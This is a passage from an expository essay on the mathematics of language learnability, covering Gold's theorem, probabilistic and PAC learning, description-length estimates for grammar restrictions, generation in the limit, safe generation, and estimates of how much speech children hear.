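Adding a deadline to Gold's model shows how much it differs from children's situation. If a learner must settle on one of any two languages that share some sentences within *n* sentences, the adversary can present *n* shared sentences, wait for the guess, and then continue with the other language. So with both an adversary and a deadline, even a class of two languages can be unlearnable. Children do face something like a deadline, but they can meet it because nobody chooses their sentences to fool them. Johnson cites an estimate that they acquire a language after about 4.28 million sentences.

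If "learnable" means acquirable, step 4 is true, but the theorem doesn't support step 1. If it means identifiable in the limit, the theorem supports step 1, but nobody has shown that step 4 is true. Johnson compares the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. This doesn't trouble people who build calculators, because the truths a calculator can't compute never come up in normal use.

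### Extra guesses and annotated examples

Recent work has looked for the smallest change to Gold's model that would make more classes learnable. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari let the learner keep a short list of guesses, and the learner succeeds if the list always contains the right language after some finite point. Two guesses are enough for the class of languages that contain every integer or all but one. One guess is always the set of all integers, and the other is the set missing only the first integer that hasn't appeared yet. If the class also includes languages missing two integers, two guesses are no longer enough.

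In general, *k* guesses work exactly when the class can be divided into *k* smaller classes that are each learnable with one guess. For some classes, such as the one that allows any finite number of integers to be missing, no fixed number of guesses is enough. This too depends on how the languages overlap. But a longer list doesn't help the learner tell which of its guesses is right.

Another approach adds information to each example, much as programmers comment their code and mathematicians write out the steps of a proof. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) model these annotations by attaching a color to each point in a string. The color depends on how many symbols could come next and still lead to a complete sentence, plus one if the string so far is already a sentence. An alphabet of *k* symbols needs at most *k*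 + 1 colors, and with them every class of languages that can be put in a numbered list is learnable.

The earlier example with *a*'s and *b*'s shows how. Suppose the learner hears "aabb", with a color marking the point just after "aab". If the two numbers have to match, "aab" is not a sentence and only *b* can follow, so the color is 1. If the numbers can differ, "aab" is already a sentence and another *b* can still follow, so the color is 2. Because the same string is colored differently in the two languages, the learner can tell the smaller language from the larger. A learner who sees color 1 has in effect found out that "aab" is not a sentence, which is a form of negative evidence.

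In July 2026 the same three researchers reduced the annotation to a single bit at the end of each string, provided that every language in the class is infinite. *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* gives a simple method for a known class. For each pair of languages in which one contains the other, the method takes a sentence from the smaller language and marks it red there and blue in the larger one. This requires knowing all the languages in the class in advance. The marks for each language can be fixed without knowing the others, but the researchers proved that no ordinary explicit rule with a fixed number of colors could do this for every class.

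One well-chosen bit of information per sentence would remove the obstacle that Gold found, so it is easier to overcome than it first appears. But that bit has to distinguish each language from every larger competing language in the class. Parents' speech comes with gestures, intonation and a shared situation, and nothing guarantees that any of these would make that distinction.

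## Learning with high probability instead of certainty

Gold's adversary can withhold a crucial sentence for any length of time, but parents don't do this. Suppose instead that sentences arrive at random, some more often than others. A learner that accepts a small chance of being wrong can then draw conclusions from what it hasn't heard. Mathematicians can also calculate how many examples it takes to learn a complicated target, which Gold's theorem leaves open.

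### Grammars with probabilities

Horning's 1969 Stanford computer science thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, contains an early result of this kind. Horning worked with context-free grammars, which build phrases from rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and attached a probability to each rule. The grammar then determines which sentences are allowed and how likely each one is.

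Horning's learner has an endless list of possible grammars, each with a prior probability. After every sentence it does the following:

1. It goes down the list, which runs roughly from most to least probable, until it finds a grammar that allows everything heard so far.
2. It multiplies that grammar's prior probability by the probability the grammar gives to the sentences heard. The product is the grammar's score.
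3. It discards every grammar whose prior probability is already below that score, because no data can raise a grammar's score above its prior.
4. It scores the grammars that remain, which are finite in number, and guesses the best.

Horning proved that as data accumulate, the probability approaches 1 that the right grammar has any given lead over every rival that predicts different sentences or different frequencies. Wrong priors only delay this, provided that the right grammar's prior isn't zero. The data could still mislead a learner, because someone whose grammar allows any number of "very"s could keep saying "It is cold" forever. But this is possible only in the sense that a fair coin could land heads forever.

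One of Horning's examples shows how probabilities help. The data are ten strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, including "baba" and "abba", with 32 letters in all. One grammar allows every such string, and the other allows only strings with an even number of *a*'s. All ten strings fit both, and no further positive example could refute the looser grammar. But the looser grammar has four options at each letter (*a* or *b*, then stop or go on), so encoding each letter takes two bits, while the stricter grammar has only three options, so it takes about 1.58.

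| Bits needed for | Any string | Even number of *a*'s |
|---|---|---|
| The grammar | 15 | 23 |
| The ten strings | 64 | 51 |
| Total | 79 | 74 |

A difference of about five bits makes the stricter grammar roughly 40 times as probable. It takes eight more bits to state but makes up for them by the twentieth letter.

Horning assumed that each sentence is independent of the one before, and called this the "really strong condition." The assumption may hold for photographs of particle tracks, one of the applications he had in mind, but it fails for conversation.

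Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that a learner can identify languages from a far larger class than Horning's, with probability 1, if the sentences' probabilities come from a family that the learner can calculate approximately. If the probabilities can be anything, random sentences help no more than Gold's texts, because a source can make the informative sentences as rare as an adversary would. In *Complexity in Language Acquisition* (2013), Clark and Lappin conclude that positive examples are informative enough as long as their distribution is not pathological.

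Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe a learner that can calculate a minimum frequency for each sentence in each candidate language. Suppose it knows that every speaker whose language allows "It is very very cold" says it at least once per thousand sentences on average. If the language allows the sentence, the chance of not hearing it in 10,000 sentences is at most about 1 in 22,000, so its absence is good evidence that the language forbids it.

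### Probably approximately correct learning

In 1984 Leslie Valiant relaxed the standard of success as well, requiring a learner only to be *probably approximately correct*. The learner gets random strings, each labelled as belonging to the language or not, and settles on a hypothesis. The hypothesis's error is the chance that it mislabels a new string from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error must be no more than ε.

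If the hypothesis class H is finite and contains the target, a learner that picks any hypothesis consistent with its examples meets this standard once the number of examples *m* satisfies

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The proof is short. A hypothesis with an error above ε labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than exp(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that even one of them survives is below |H| exp(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula.

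Choosing one hypothesis from a class of 2^*n* takes *n* bits, and ln|H| is about 0.693*n*. For 700 bits, roughly the best guess for English syntax, ln|H| is 485. With ε and δ both at 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and the learner needs 100 × 489.8, or about 49,000 examples. The last column of the table compares the results with the 4.28 million sentences that, by the estimate Johnson cites, children hear while acquiring a language.

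| Target | Bits | Labelled examples | Compared with 4.28 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English syntax | 700 | 49,000 | About 1% |
| Yudkowsky's imaginary definition of value | 8,000 | 555,000 | About 13% |
| All knowledge of English | 12.5 million | 866 million | About 200 times as many |

Each extra bit in the target adds about 69 examples. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 921 examples. Improving accuracy takes many more, since reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of examples needed by ten.

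The figure for all of English is a number of examples that is enough for any class of that size, and some classes need far fewer. A yes-or-no label also carries at most one bit, much less than a child gets from being told what a word means. The figure therefore doesn't mean that children face an impossible task.

The main reason not to apply the 49,000 figure to children is that it assumes the learner gets examples labeled as good or bad. A learner that hears only good sentences could adopt the hypothesis that every string of words is a sentence. It would never be wrong about anything it heard, so its error would technically be zero under the definition. The figure applies better to AI developers, because they can pay people to label both good and bad examples.

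A learner with an error rate of 1% can also be completely ignorant of a rare construction. Hsu and Chater estimate that a child hears some six million words a year, but only about 1.2 sentences relevant to the restriction on "wanna". A learner that never mastered the restriction would still pass Valiant's test easily. If human values are fragile, a similar gap in learning them could be harmful.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the size of the largest set of strings that the hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. The finite languages can label any finite set of strings in every way, so their VC dimension is infinite, and no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them. Yet a learner that just memorizes sentences can learn every one of them by Gold's standard. Clark and Lappin point out that a memorizer can't learn a language with a million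 sentences from 1,000 examples, but might from a few million. Limiting the number of examples therefore makes complexity matter again, and this memorizer needs more examples as the number of sentences grows because it never generalizes.

### Prediction error and complexity

In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2007) require neither labels nor independent sentences. They assume that a computable process, with access to random coin flips, produces everything the learner hears. The learner receives this as a stream of 0s and 1s and predicts each symbol before it arrives by combining the predictions of every program that could have produced the stream so far. A program of *L* bits gets a starting weight of 2^−*L*, so shorter programs start with more weight.

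In symbols, Solomonoff's limit on this learner's total error is

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

Here *s*ⱼ is the expected squared difference between the learner's probability that the *j*th symbol is 0 and the true probability, and *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source.

The limit is proportional to *K* because the true program is in the learner's mixture with a weight of at least 2^−*K*. The learner's probability for whatever it hears is therefore never less than 2^−*K* times the true probability. If it used its predictions to compress the stream, it would waste at most *K* bits on average, however long it listened. Every bad prediction adds to this waste, so bad predictions must become increasingly rare.

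For a source of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 347. On average, the learner's probabilities would be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 34,700 symbols in an endless stream. Chater and Vitányi prove similar limits on mistakes about grammar, assuming the input contains no errors. The total probability the learner gives to ungrammatical next words stays below a fixed multiple of *K*. The learner never treats a possible word as impossible, and with a 1,000-bit source it would underrate the actual next word by a factor of 100 fewer than 200 times on average.

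This learner can succeed even if it disagrees with its teachers about infinitely many sentences, as Chater and Vitányi expect any two native speakers to do, provided that almost nobody would ever say those sentences. The result also limits how much a built-in idea of grammar could help. Chater and Vitányi estimate that a few hundred bits, or a few thousand at most, would describe the basic machinery of phrase structure grammar. A learner without that machinery would have at most that much more to learn, and the limit on its errors would rise in proportion.

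But *K* covers the whole source, including what people know and choose to talk about, so putting the 700 bits for syntax into the formula doesn't give a prediction about children. The theorem also limits the total error without specifying when the errors occur. The most serious problem is that no computer can run this learner exactly. A real learner has to use a short description of what it has heard, without knowing whether a shorter one exists. Chater and Vitányi leave open whether such approximations learn nearly as well or extract very little. So the linear bound applies to the information in the data, and a brain or a machine might not be able to extract all of it.

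### When a restriction pays for itself

Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, turn the same preference for short descriptions into a calculation that people can carry out. They use the minimum description length principle, by which the learner picks the grammar with the smallest total of

bits to state the grammar + bits to encode every sentence heard, using that grammar

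A restriction makes the grammar longer, but it shortens the encoding of sentences because the learner no longer assigns probability to sentences that never occur. Hsu and Chater compare it to an efficient appliance, which costs more to buy but saves money with each use. The learner adopts the restriction once it has shortened the encoding of sentences by more, in total, than it lengthens the grammar.

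The restriction on "donate", which rules out "I donated the library a book", adds about 45 bits to the grammar in the shorter of their two codes. Each correct use of "donate" saves 2.3 bits, so 20 uses would offset the addition. The new grammar also predicts "give" better, since "donate" no longer distorts the figures for it. Including those savings, each use of "donate" in the spoken part of the British National Corpus saves 4.9 bits, so about nine uses are enough. A child would hear that many in 1.3 years. In the longer code, which combines grammar with vocabulary, it would take 18 uses and 2.5 years.

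Until then, the learner prefers the simpler grammar and will say "I donated the library a book". Afterwards it stops, although nobody has corrected it. Children similarly overuse a pattern with such verbs at first and later give it up.

Hsu and Chater made this calculation for 19 restrictions, using a large collection of British English, a large collection of American English, the spoken part of each, and a small collection of speech to children. The speech to children contained enough examples for only four of the restrictions. The table gives the range of estimated times for nine of the 19 under the longer code. The shorter code roughly halves these times.

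| Restriction on | A sentence it rules out | Years of listening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening "is" at the end of a sentence | Jimmy is shorter than she's | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| "fall" | I fell the ball | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| "donate" | I donated the library a book | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| "shout" | I shouted her the idea | 5.5 to 20 |
| "gonna" | I'm gonna the store | 0.6 to 59 |
| "create" | I created her a sculpture | 20 to 54 |
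| "suggest" | I suggested her the idea | 36 to 71, or never |
| "that" in some questions | Who do you think that called mom? | 19 to 757 |
| "wanna" | Which team do you wanna win? | 576 to 38,442, or never |

The restrictions on "is", "what is", "donate", "come", "fall" and "strike" were clearly learnable within a few years. Those on "disappear", "arrive", "hit" and "shout" were mostly learnable. Estimates for "going to", "who is", "whisper", "pour" and "vanish" varied widely from one collection to another. For example, the restriction on "going to" would take seven months to learn from the speech to children, because "gonna" was so common in it, but 59 years from the spoken American English.

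Language statistics were not enough to learn the restrictions on "want to", "that", "suggest" and "create". Speakers leave "that" out of such questions about 95% of the time even where grammar allows it, so its absence where grammar forbids it is weak evidence of a restriction, and each example saves at most 0.3 bits. For "suggest", each relevant sentence saves five or six bits, but a child would hear one at most once every two years.

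Most young adults nevertheless know these restrictions. Hsu and Chater's learner treated each verb separately, which may make learning look slower than it is. A child who already had a category of verbs that take no object could add another verb to it from fewer examples. Hsu and Chater also cite a finding that most fifth graders couldn't identify sentences with a wrongly inserted "that", which is at least consistent with the prediction that this restriction is hard to learn.

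They also compared their estimates with an experiment by Theakston, in which children judged whether ungrammatical sentences were acceptable. Across eight verbs, eight-year-olds accepted more of the errors that the method rates as hard to unlearn, although "pour" didn't fit this pattern. The estimates matched the children's answers better than the verbs' frequencies did. Eight verbs are too few to show that children weigh grammars in this way, but the results suggest that the method ranks difficulty sensibly.

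### Finding the right hypothesis

In these calculations, the learner compares two grammars that Hsu and Chater wrote for it. A child must first come up with the right grammar, which may not be feasible even with plentiful data. Clark and Lappin consider this the real problem of language learning, more serious than the lack of negative evidence.

Their main example is a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant about deterministic finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. They proved that no efficient method can learn these machines from random labelled examples, assuming that certain problems used in cryptography, such as factoring very large numbers, have no fast solution. Some of the machines in effect have a code built into them, so a learner that could predict which strings they accept could break the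 code. Nobody has proved the assumption, and a fast solution to the cryptographic problems would remove the support for the result.

Given the assumption, a target can need only a modest number of examples and still be impractical to learn. For a class of 2^700 hypotheses, the formula gives about 49,000 labelled examples, whatever those hypotheses are. Any hypothesis that fits all of those examples is probably good, but the learner may have no practical way to find one.

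The result applies even to machines that accept only a finite number of strings. Other hardness proofs use a finite set of 2^*n* grammars, each defined by the settings of *n* two-way switches. This resembles Chomsky's 1980s proposal that children are born with a finite set of possible grammars and only have to set a few switches. Clark and Lappin conclude that a finite set of candidates is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning to be feasible.

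The form of the hypotheses matters more. Deterministic automata become efficiently learnable if the learner can ask a teacher whether particular strings belong to the language. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several next steps at the same point, describe the same languages, often more compactly. But the same teacher isn't enough to make them efficiently learnable, so a shorter description can be harder to find.

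Restricting the grammars can help. Abe showed in 1988 that limiting the "locality" of grammars makes some context-free languages, and some slightly more complex ones, learnable in a reasonable time. Clark and Lappin favor grammars whose categories correspond to patterns a learner can observe, such as which words and phrases can replace one another. The efficient method for substitutable languages works this way, and later versions allow categories to overlap, as they do in English.

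Hardness results of this kind also concern the worst cases in a class. Clark and Lappin compare the situation to logic puzzles in which a computer must make every condition on a list true at once. Puzzles with few conditions usually have many solutions, those with very many are plainly impossible, and the hard ones fall in a narrow range between. Children learn their languages, so human grammars must be among the easier cases, at least for human learners. Another target with the same number of bits could be hard to learn.

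## Producing correct sentences without identifying the language

Gold's learner has to identify the language it is hearing, which a child doesn't need to do in order to speak. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that after each example the learner produces a sentence instead of identifying the language. The learner *generates in the limit* if, after some finite point, every sentence it produces belongs to the language and is one it hasn't yet heard. As in Gold's model, an adversary chooses the order of the examples, and nobody tells the learner whether its own sentences are correct.

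Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of infinite languages (one that can be put in a numbered list), some learner can produce correct new sentences without identifying the language. The languages must be infinite because a learner would run out of new sentences in a finite one. The learner must also be able to check whether a string belongs to any language on the list. The infinite regular languages meet these conditions, although no single learner can identify every one of them from positive examples.

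A learner can still produce correct numbers from the arithmetic progressions that defeated identification. Suppose it hears 4 and 7. It can't tell whether the progression starts at 4, starts far below it or has no start, and the adversary can keep it from ever settling on the right answer. But every progression that contains 4 and 7 also contains 10, 13, 16 and so on, so the learner can keep counting up in threes without making a mistake.

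### Retreating to narrower languages

Counting in threes works because some new numbers belong to every candidate that fits the data. But in one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each language is an upward progression of evenly spaced numbers plus a finite set of stray numbers. Everything the learner has heard might be stray, so it can't be sure of any new number. It can still take the two largest numbers so far and continue with the same spacing. Once it has heard two numbers from the progression that are larger than every stray, it will always be right, though it won't know this.

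The general method works for any list of candidates. At step *t*, the learner does the following:

1. It takes the first *t* candidates on the list and drops any that lack a sentence it has heard.
2. It keeps a remaining candidate only if that candidate lies inside every remaining one above it on the list.
3. It produces a new sentence from the last candidate it kept.

Suppose the first five sets on the list are the positive integers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers, the multiples of 4, and the multiples of 4 except 20. The target is the multiples of 4.

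| New example | Last candidate kept | Learner's output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All positive integers | 1 | No |
| 24 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 36 | Multiples of 3 | 6 | No |
| 8 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 16 | Multiples of 4 except 20 | 28 | Yes |

At the third step, the even numbers fit the data but don't lie inside the multiples of 3, so the learner skips them. The 8 then rules out the multiples of 3. By the last step the learner is using the wrong language, but its output is still correct because that language lies inside the target.

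The method always succeeds eventually because only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. Each of them either contains the whole target or lacks one of the target's sentences. The adversary must eventually show that missing sentence, which rules the candidate out. Once all such candidates are ruled out, the target lies inside every earlier candidate that remains, so the learner keeps the target. Any candidate it keeps further down the list lies inside the target. But the learner never finds out which of the candidates it has kept is the target, so it hasn't identified the language.

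### Correct but narrow

If the list contains ever narrower languages, the learner may keep switching to narrower ones forever. By this standard, someone who says only "It is very cold", "It is very very cold" and so on has succeeded at English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar pattern in people who join a new community. At first newcomers say things nobody there would say, then they match the local usage, and later they use a smaller and smaller part of it.

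Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if a collection of languages isn't identifiable in Gold's sense, no learner can eventually become able to produce every sentence it hasn't heard and nothing outside the language. Their proof assumes that one can compute whether the learner could ever produce a given string, which is true of any system that writes one word or symbol at a time, as language models do.

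Full coverage is as hard as identification because it would supply the missing negative evidence. Anyone could check whether the learner could produce "aab", and if it couldn't, "aab" would not be in the language. Drawing the examples at random doesn't help, and neither does letting the learner miss a finite number of sentences, at least if it must eventually settle on a fixed range of output. But if the learner also gets examples of strings outside the language, full coverage becomes possible for every countable collection.

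Partial coverage is easier. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, rank a language's sentences by importance and measure what share of the top *n* the learner produces before hearing them, as *n* grows. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei had found a method that guarantees a share of one eighth, and later one that guarantees half. A learner that makes no random choices can't guarantee more than half, even if it knows the language, because the adversary can keep showing the most important remaining sentence. Cai and colleagues reach the same figure more simply. They also show that random choices raise the guaranteed share to 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, if the adversary can't react to what the learner says.

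These figures count everything the learner says over an endless run, but its range at any one time can still be very narrow. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that for some collections, no learner can keep its range above a fixed share of the language.

A learner can cover more of the language if it is allowed to keep making some mistakes. If the adversary only ever shows a tenth of the language, a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes can guarantee to cover only a twentieth. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, show that a learner can cover at least nine tenths if it may keep making mistakes, as long as they become ever rarer. Adults still make occasional mistakes when they speak, so this may be the more realistic standard.

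### Wrong examples and sample size

A single wrong example can make identification impossible, as it does for the languages that each lack one integer. But Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation remains possible for every countable collection of languages even if infinitely many examples are wrong and infinitely many sentences never appear, as long as the share of wrong examples shrinks to zero.

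If the share of wrong examples stays fixed, generation fails for some collections of languages. For example, all strings could be divided into eleven equal groups, with each of eleven languages leaving out a different group. An adversary who draws evenly from all the groups will give wrong examples about 9% of the time, whichever language is the target. The examples never show which language is the target, and every string is wrong in one of the languages, so no string is a safe choice. With an error rate of 10%, this kind of failure requires more than ten languages. The speech children hear probably contains a fairly steady share of errors, but nobody arranges them to keep the language ambiguous.

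Noise more easily prevents broad coverage. For some collections of languages, infinitely many wrong examples make it impossible, however rare they are, although it becomes possible again if difficult examples can't come too early. Noise is also more harmful when learners must succeed after a number of examples fixed in advance. Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* that one wrong string makes this impossible for some collections, but if learners can succeed on a collection despite one wrong string, they can succeed despite any finite number.

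Without noise, for every finite collection of languages there is a number of examples that is enough for the learner. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large this number can be. It depends on how the languages overlap. If two languages share exactly 1,000 sentences, the adversary can show all of them, and any new sentence is then wrong in at least one of the two languages. The learner therefore needs 1,001 examples.

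| Kind of language | Examples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Context-free | No computable limit, even for two languages |
| Regular | Double-exponential in the number of languages |
| Regular, and defined by counting short substrings | Exponential |
| Patterns with blanks to fill in | At least exponential |

For context-free languages, Arenas and colleagues turn any computer program into two grammars. If the program halts after *t* steps, the grammars share exactly 2^*t* sentences, so a program that halts after 30 steps gives more than a billion shared sentences. No general method can predict whether a program will halt, so none can determine how many examples are enough. Even a class that is identifiable in Gold's sense, such as the pattern languages, can take an impractical number of examples.

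These are worst cases, and children learn grammar from a few million sentences. But these cases show that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem can't by itself explain how children learn so quickly. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* adds that most of this research does not account for the computation required.

### Sentences that are correct but harmful

Because a grammatical sentence can still do harm, *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language, made up of harmful strings. A string is safe if it belongs to the target language and not to the harmful one. The learner gets labelled examples of both languages and must eventually produce only new, safe strings. If there are only finitely many safe strings, or none, it must eventually give a special signal instead. A string that first appears as an example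 of the target language may later appear as an example of the harmful one.

The harmful examples provide some negative evidence, but identifying the safe language is still impossible in general. Strings that belong to neither language never appear, so the learner gets much less information than it would from Gold's informant.

Safe generation is at least as hard as ordinary identification, because a learner could use a safe generator to identify languages. The learner presents one candidate language to the generator as the target and another as the harmful language. If the generator signals that nothing is safe, the first candidate lies inside the second. Such comparisons let the learner put each language ahead of any larger one that contains it, and then guess the first language that fits the data. That guess would eventually be right for every collection of languages, which Gold showed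 to be impossible. So no learner can generate safely for every collection.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also work out what would make safe generation possible:

| What the learner can rely on | Is this always enough? |
|---|---|
| Both the target and the harmful language come from identifiable collections | No |
| A reliable way to tell whether one language lies inside another | No |
| Both of the above | Yes |
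| Every possible pair of languages leaves infinitely many safe strings | Yes |
| Only finitely many of the target's strings are harmful | Yes |

When infinitely many safe strings are guaranteed, the learner can assume the narrowest plausible target and the broadest plausible harmful language. Without that guarantee, these assumptions might leave it with no strings to produce even when safe ones exist. When only finitely many of the target's strings are harmful, all of them eventually appear among the examples, and the learner can't produce them after that because it never repeats an example.

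Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that defining harm too broadly can itself make the task impossible, while safety is achievable when defined narrowly. They acknowledge that their model allows far stranger harmful languages than developers may face. A ban on every string containing the word "bomb", for example, would be easy to follow.

### Where the boundary lies

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a learner only has to stay within some infinite part of a language to generate correct sentences, but has to know the language's whole boundary to identify it. Reliably correct behavior can therefore be easier to learn than the full target.

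If learners can produce correct sentences without identifying the language, they may not need to master a complex target to behave well. This helps the argument from grammar, but it also makes children's correct speech weaker evidence that they have mastered such a target, since even the incorrect first-auxiliary rule produces every simple question correctly.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study prompts, opening words that the learner must complete. Their positive result still holds if every candidate language allows infinitely many completions of each prompt. But even with only two candidates, there may be no number of examples that guarantees a correct completion. Suppose both languages allow every string that starts with *a*. One also allows strings of odd length that start with *b*, while the other allows those of even length. The adversary can show a million strings that start with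 *a* and then give the prompt *b*. Even if the learner has made no mistakes until then, it can only guess whether the completed string should have odd or even length.

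## What children actually hear

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. Even a rare kind of sentence could turn up hundreds of times in that many words. Linguists disagree about how often children hear sentences that would teach them the question rule, and about how much children learn from adults' reactions to their mistakes.

### Estimating the number of words

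*The Early Catastrophe* (Hart and Risley, 2003), an article drawn from the pair's 1995 book, gives the best-known figures. Hart and Risley observed 42 American families for an hour a month, from before the child's first birthday until the child turned three. Parents in professional families addressed an average of 2,153 words an hour to the child, compared with 1,251 in working-class families and 616 in families on welfare. At 100 waking hours a week, Hart and Risley calculated, the children would hear about 45, 26 and 13 million words by age four. These totals assume that parents talk as much all day as they do with an observer in the room, and the welfare figure is based on only six families.

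Later researchers replaced the observer with LENA, a small recorder that the child wears all day, and software that estimates how many words adults say. For *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017) collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children up to four years old. WBGO (2018), a public radio station, reported that the gap between high- and low-income groups was about 4 million words by age four, compared with Hart and Risley's 30 million. The gap came close to 30 million only between the most and least talkative 2% of families.

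Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, uses a rough upper limit of a million words a month and a lower limit of 100,000 for children who hear little speech. Dąbrowska assumes 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day and calls the result conservative. Her number of hours is low, but her hourly rate is higher than the averages in the home studies reviewed in *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, which ranged from 972 to 2,729 words an hour.

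The table uses Yang and colleagues' conversions to age five for the first two methods.

| Method | Millions of words by age five |
|---|---|
| One-hour visits to 42 homes | 15 to 55 |
| Automatic counts from day-long recordings | 10 to 35 |
| Upper and lower monthly rates | 6 to 60 |
| 3,600 words an hour from age one | 42 |

Researchers have transcribed very little of this speech. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, note that CHILDES, the main public archive of conversations with children, contains only about 29 million words of English. That is roughly what one child hears by age five, and the recordings come from many children in many studies.

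Hart and Risley report that all 42 children learned to talk, although some heard more than three times as much speech as others. The children's vocabularies varied much more. By the time they were three, the researchers had recorded an average of 1,116 different words from children in professional families and 525 from children in families on welfare. Grammar may have varied too. At nine or ten, 29 of the children took a language test that included a section on syntax, and their scores correlated strongly (0.74) with how fast their vocabularies had been growing at three. The families differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that hearing more speech caused the better scores.

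### Overheard speech

Hart and Risley counted words addressed to the child, while LENA's software also counts words that nearby adults say to one another. The difference matters most in places where adults seldom talk to infants. Yang and colleagues cite work by Cristia and colleagues (2019) among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, and by Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. In both places, small children are seldom spoken to but hear other people's conversations. The Tseltal children still said their first words and began combining words at about the usual ages.

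Counting everything a child can hear also changes the comparison between rich and poor families. According to WBGO, a study of five poor and working-class American communities failed to replicate Hart and Risley's result. The poorest children in South Baltimore heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley's poorest group.

Researchers still disagree about how much children learn from overheard speech. In experiments by Nameera Akhtar and others, toddlers learned new words from conversations between other people. But when Weisleder and Fernald (2013) recorded low-income Spanish-speaking families, infants who heard more speech addressed to them later had larger vocabularies, and the amount they overheard made no difference. Dąbrowska describes a hearing child of deaf parents who learned little English from television before adults began talking with him. *Everyday language input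 and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson et al., 2023) found that children who heard more adult talk produced more speech themselves, though talkative children may also get adults to talk more.

Most of this evidence concerns vocabulary or the amount children say. Overheard speech could be more useful for learning grammar, since adults probably use more complicated sentences with each other than with a two-year-old.

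### How often decisive questions occur

A question is decisive if it fits the main-clause rule but not the first-auxiliary rule. Chomsky said in 1980 that a person "might go through much or all of his life" without hearing one. Pullum and Scholz found such questions in every collection of text they searched, including the *Wall Street Journal*, an Oscar Wilde play and the television comedy *Mork & Mindy*.

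They also found three such questions in a conversation with a two-year-old named Nina. One was "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The corresponding statement is roughly "The other dolly that was in here is there", and its first auxiliary is "was". Someone who followed the first-auxiliary rule would ask "Where was the other dolly that in here is?" Questions with "where" or "how" can be as decisive as yes/no questions.

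Pullum and Scholz used Hart and Risley's figures to estimate how many such questions children hear by age three. A child in a family on welfare would have heard about 10 million words. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30%, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of those are decisive, the child hears 7,500. The same calculation gives 22,500 for a child in a professional family, who would have heard 30 million words. The 1% is the weakest figure because it comes largely from a newspaper.

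Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, counted speech to children instead. They searched all 56 files of Nina's conversations and found that the one Pullum and Scholz had used contained more decisive questions than any other. They also searched recordings of another child, Adam. The last row of the table shows each rate applied to the 2.5 million utterances in Pullum and Scholz's lower estimate.

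| | *Wall Street Journal* | Speech to Nina | Speech to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences searched | – | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions among them | 500 | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Decisive questions | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Share of questions | 1% | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Share of all sentences | 0.3% (if 30% are questions) | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Expected by age three | 7,500 | 750 | 490 |

So even at Legate and Yang's rates, a child who hears relatively little speech would hear several hundred decisive questions by age three. Pullum and Scholz had allowed that their estimate might be ten times too high, which would leave 750, the same number Nina's rate gives. Legate and Yang doubt that five of the 18 examples are decisive, because a child might take "what" as the subject of a question such as "What's that you're drawing?" Without those five, the totals fall to about 590 and 250.

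All 18 begin with a word like "where" or "what". Neither child's recordings contained a decisive yes/no question, the kind Chomsky discussed. However, a search of 66,871 sentences could easily miss a kind of question that occurs once in 22,000 sentences, and at that rate a child would hear roughly 110 of them by age three.

### Whether several hundred is enough

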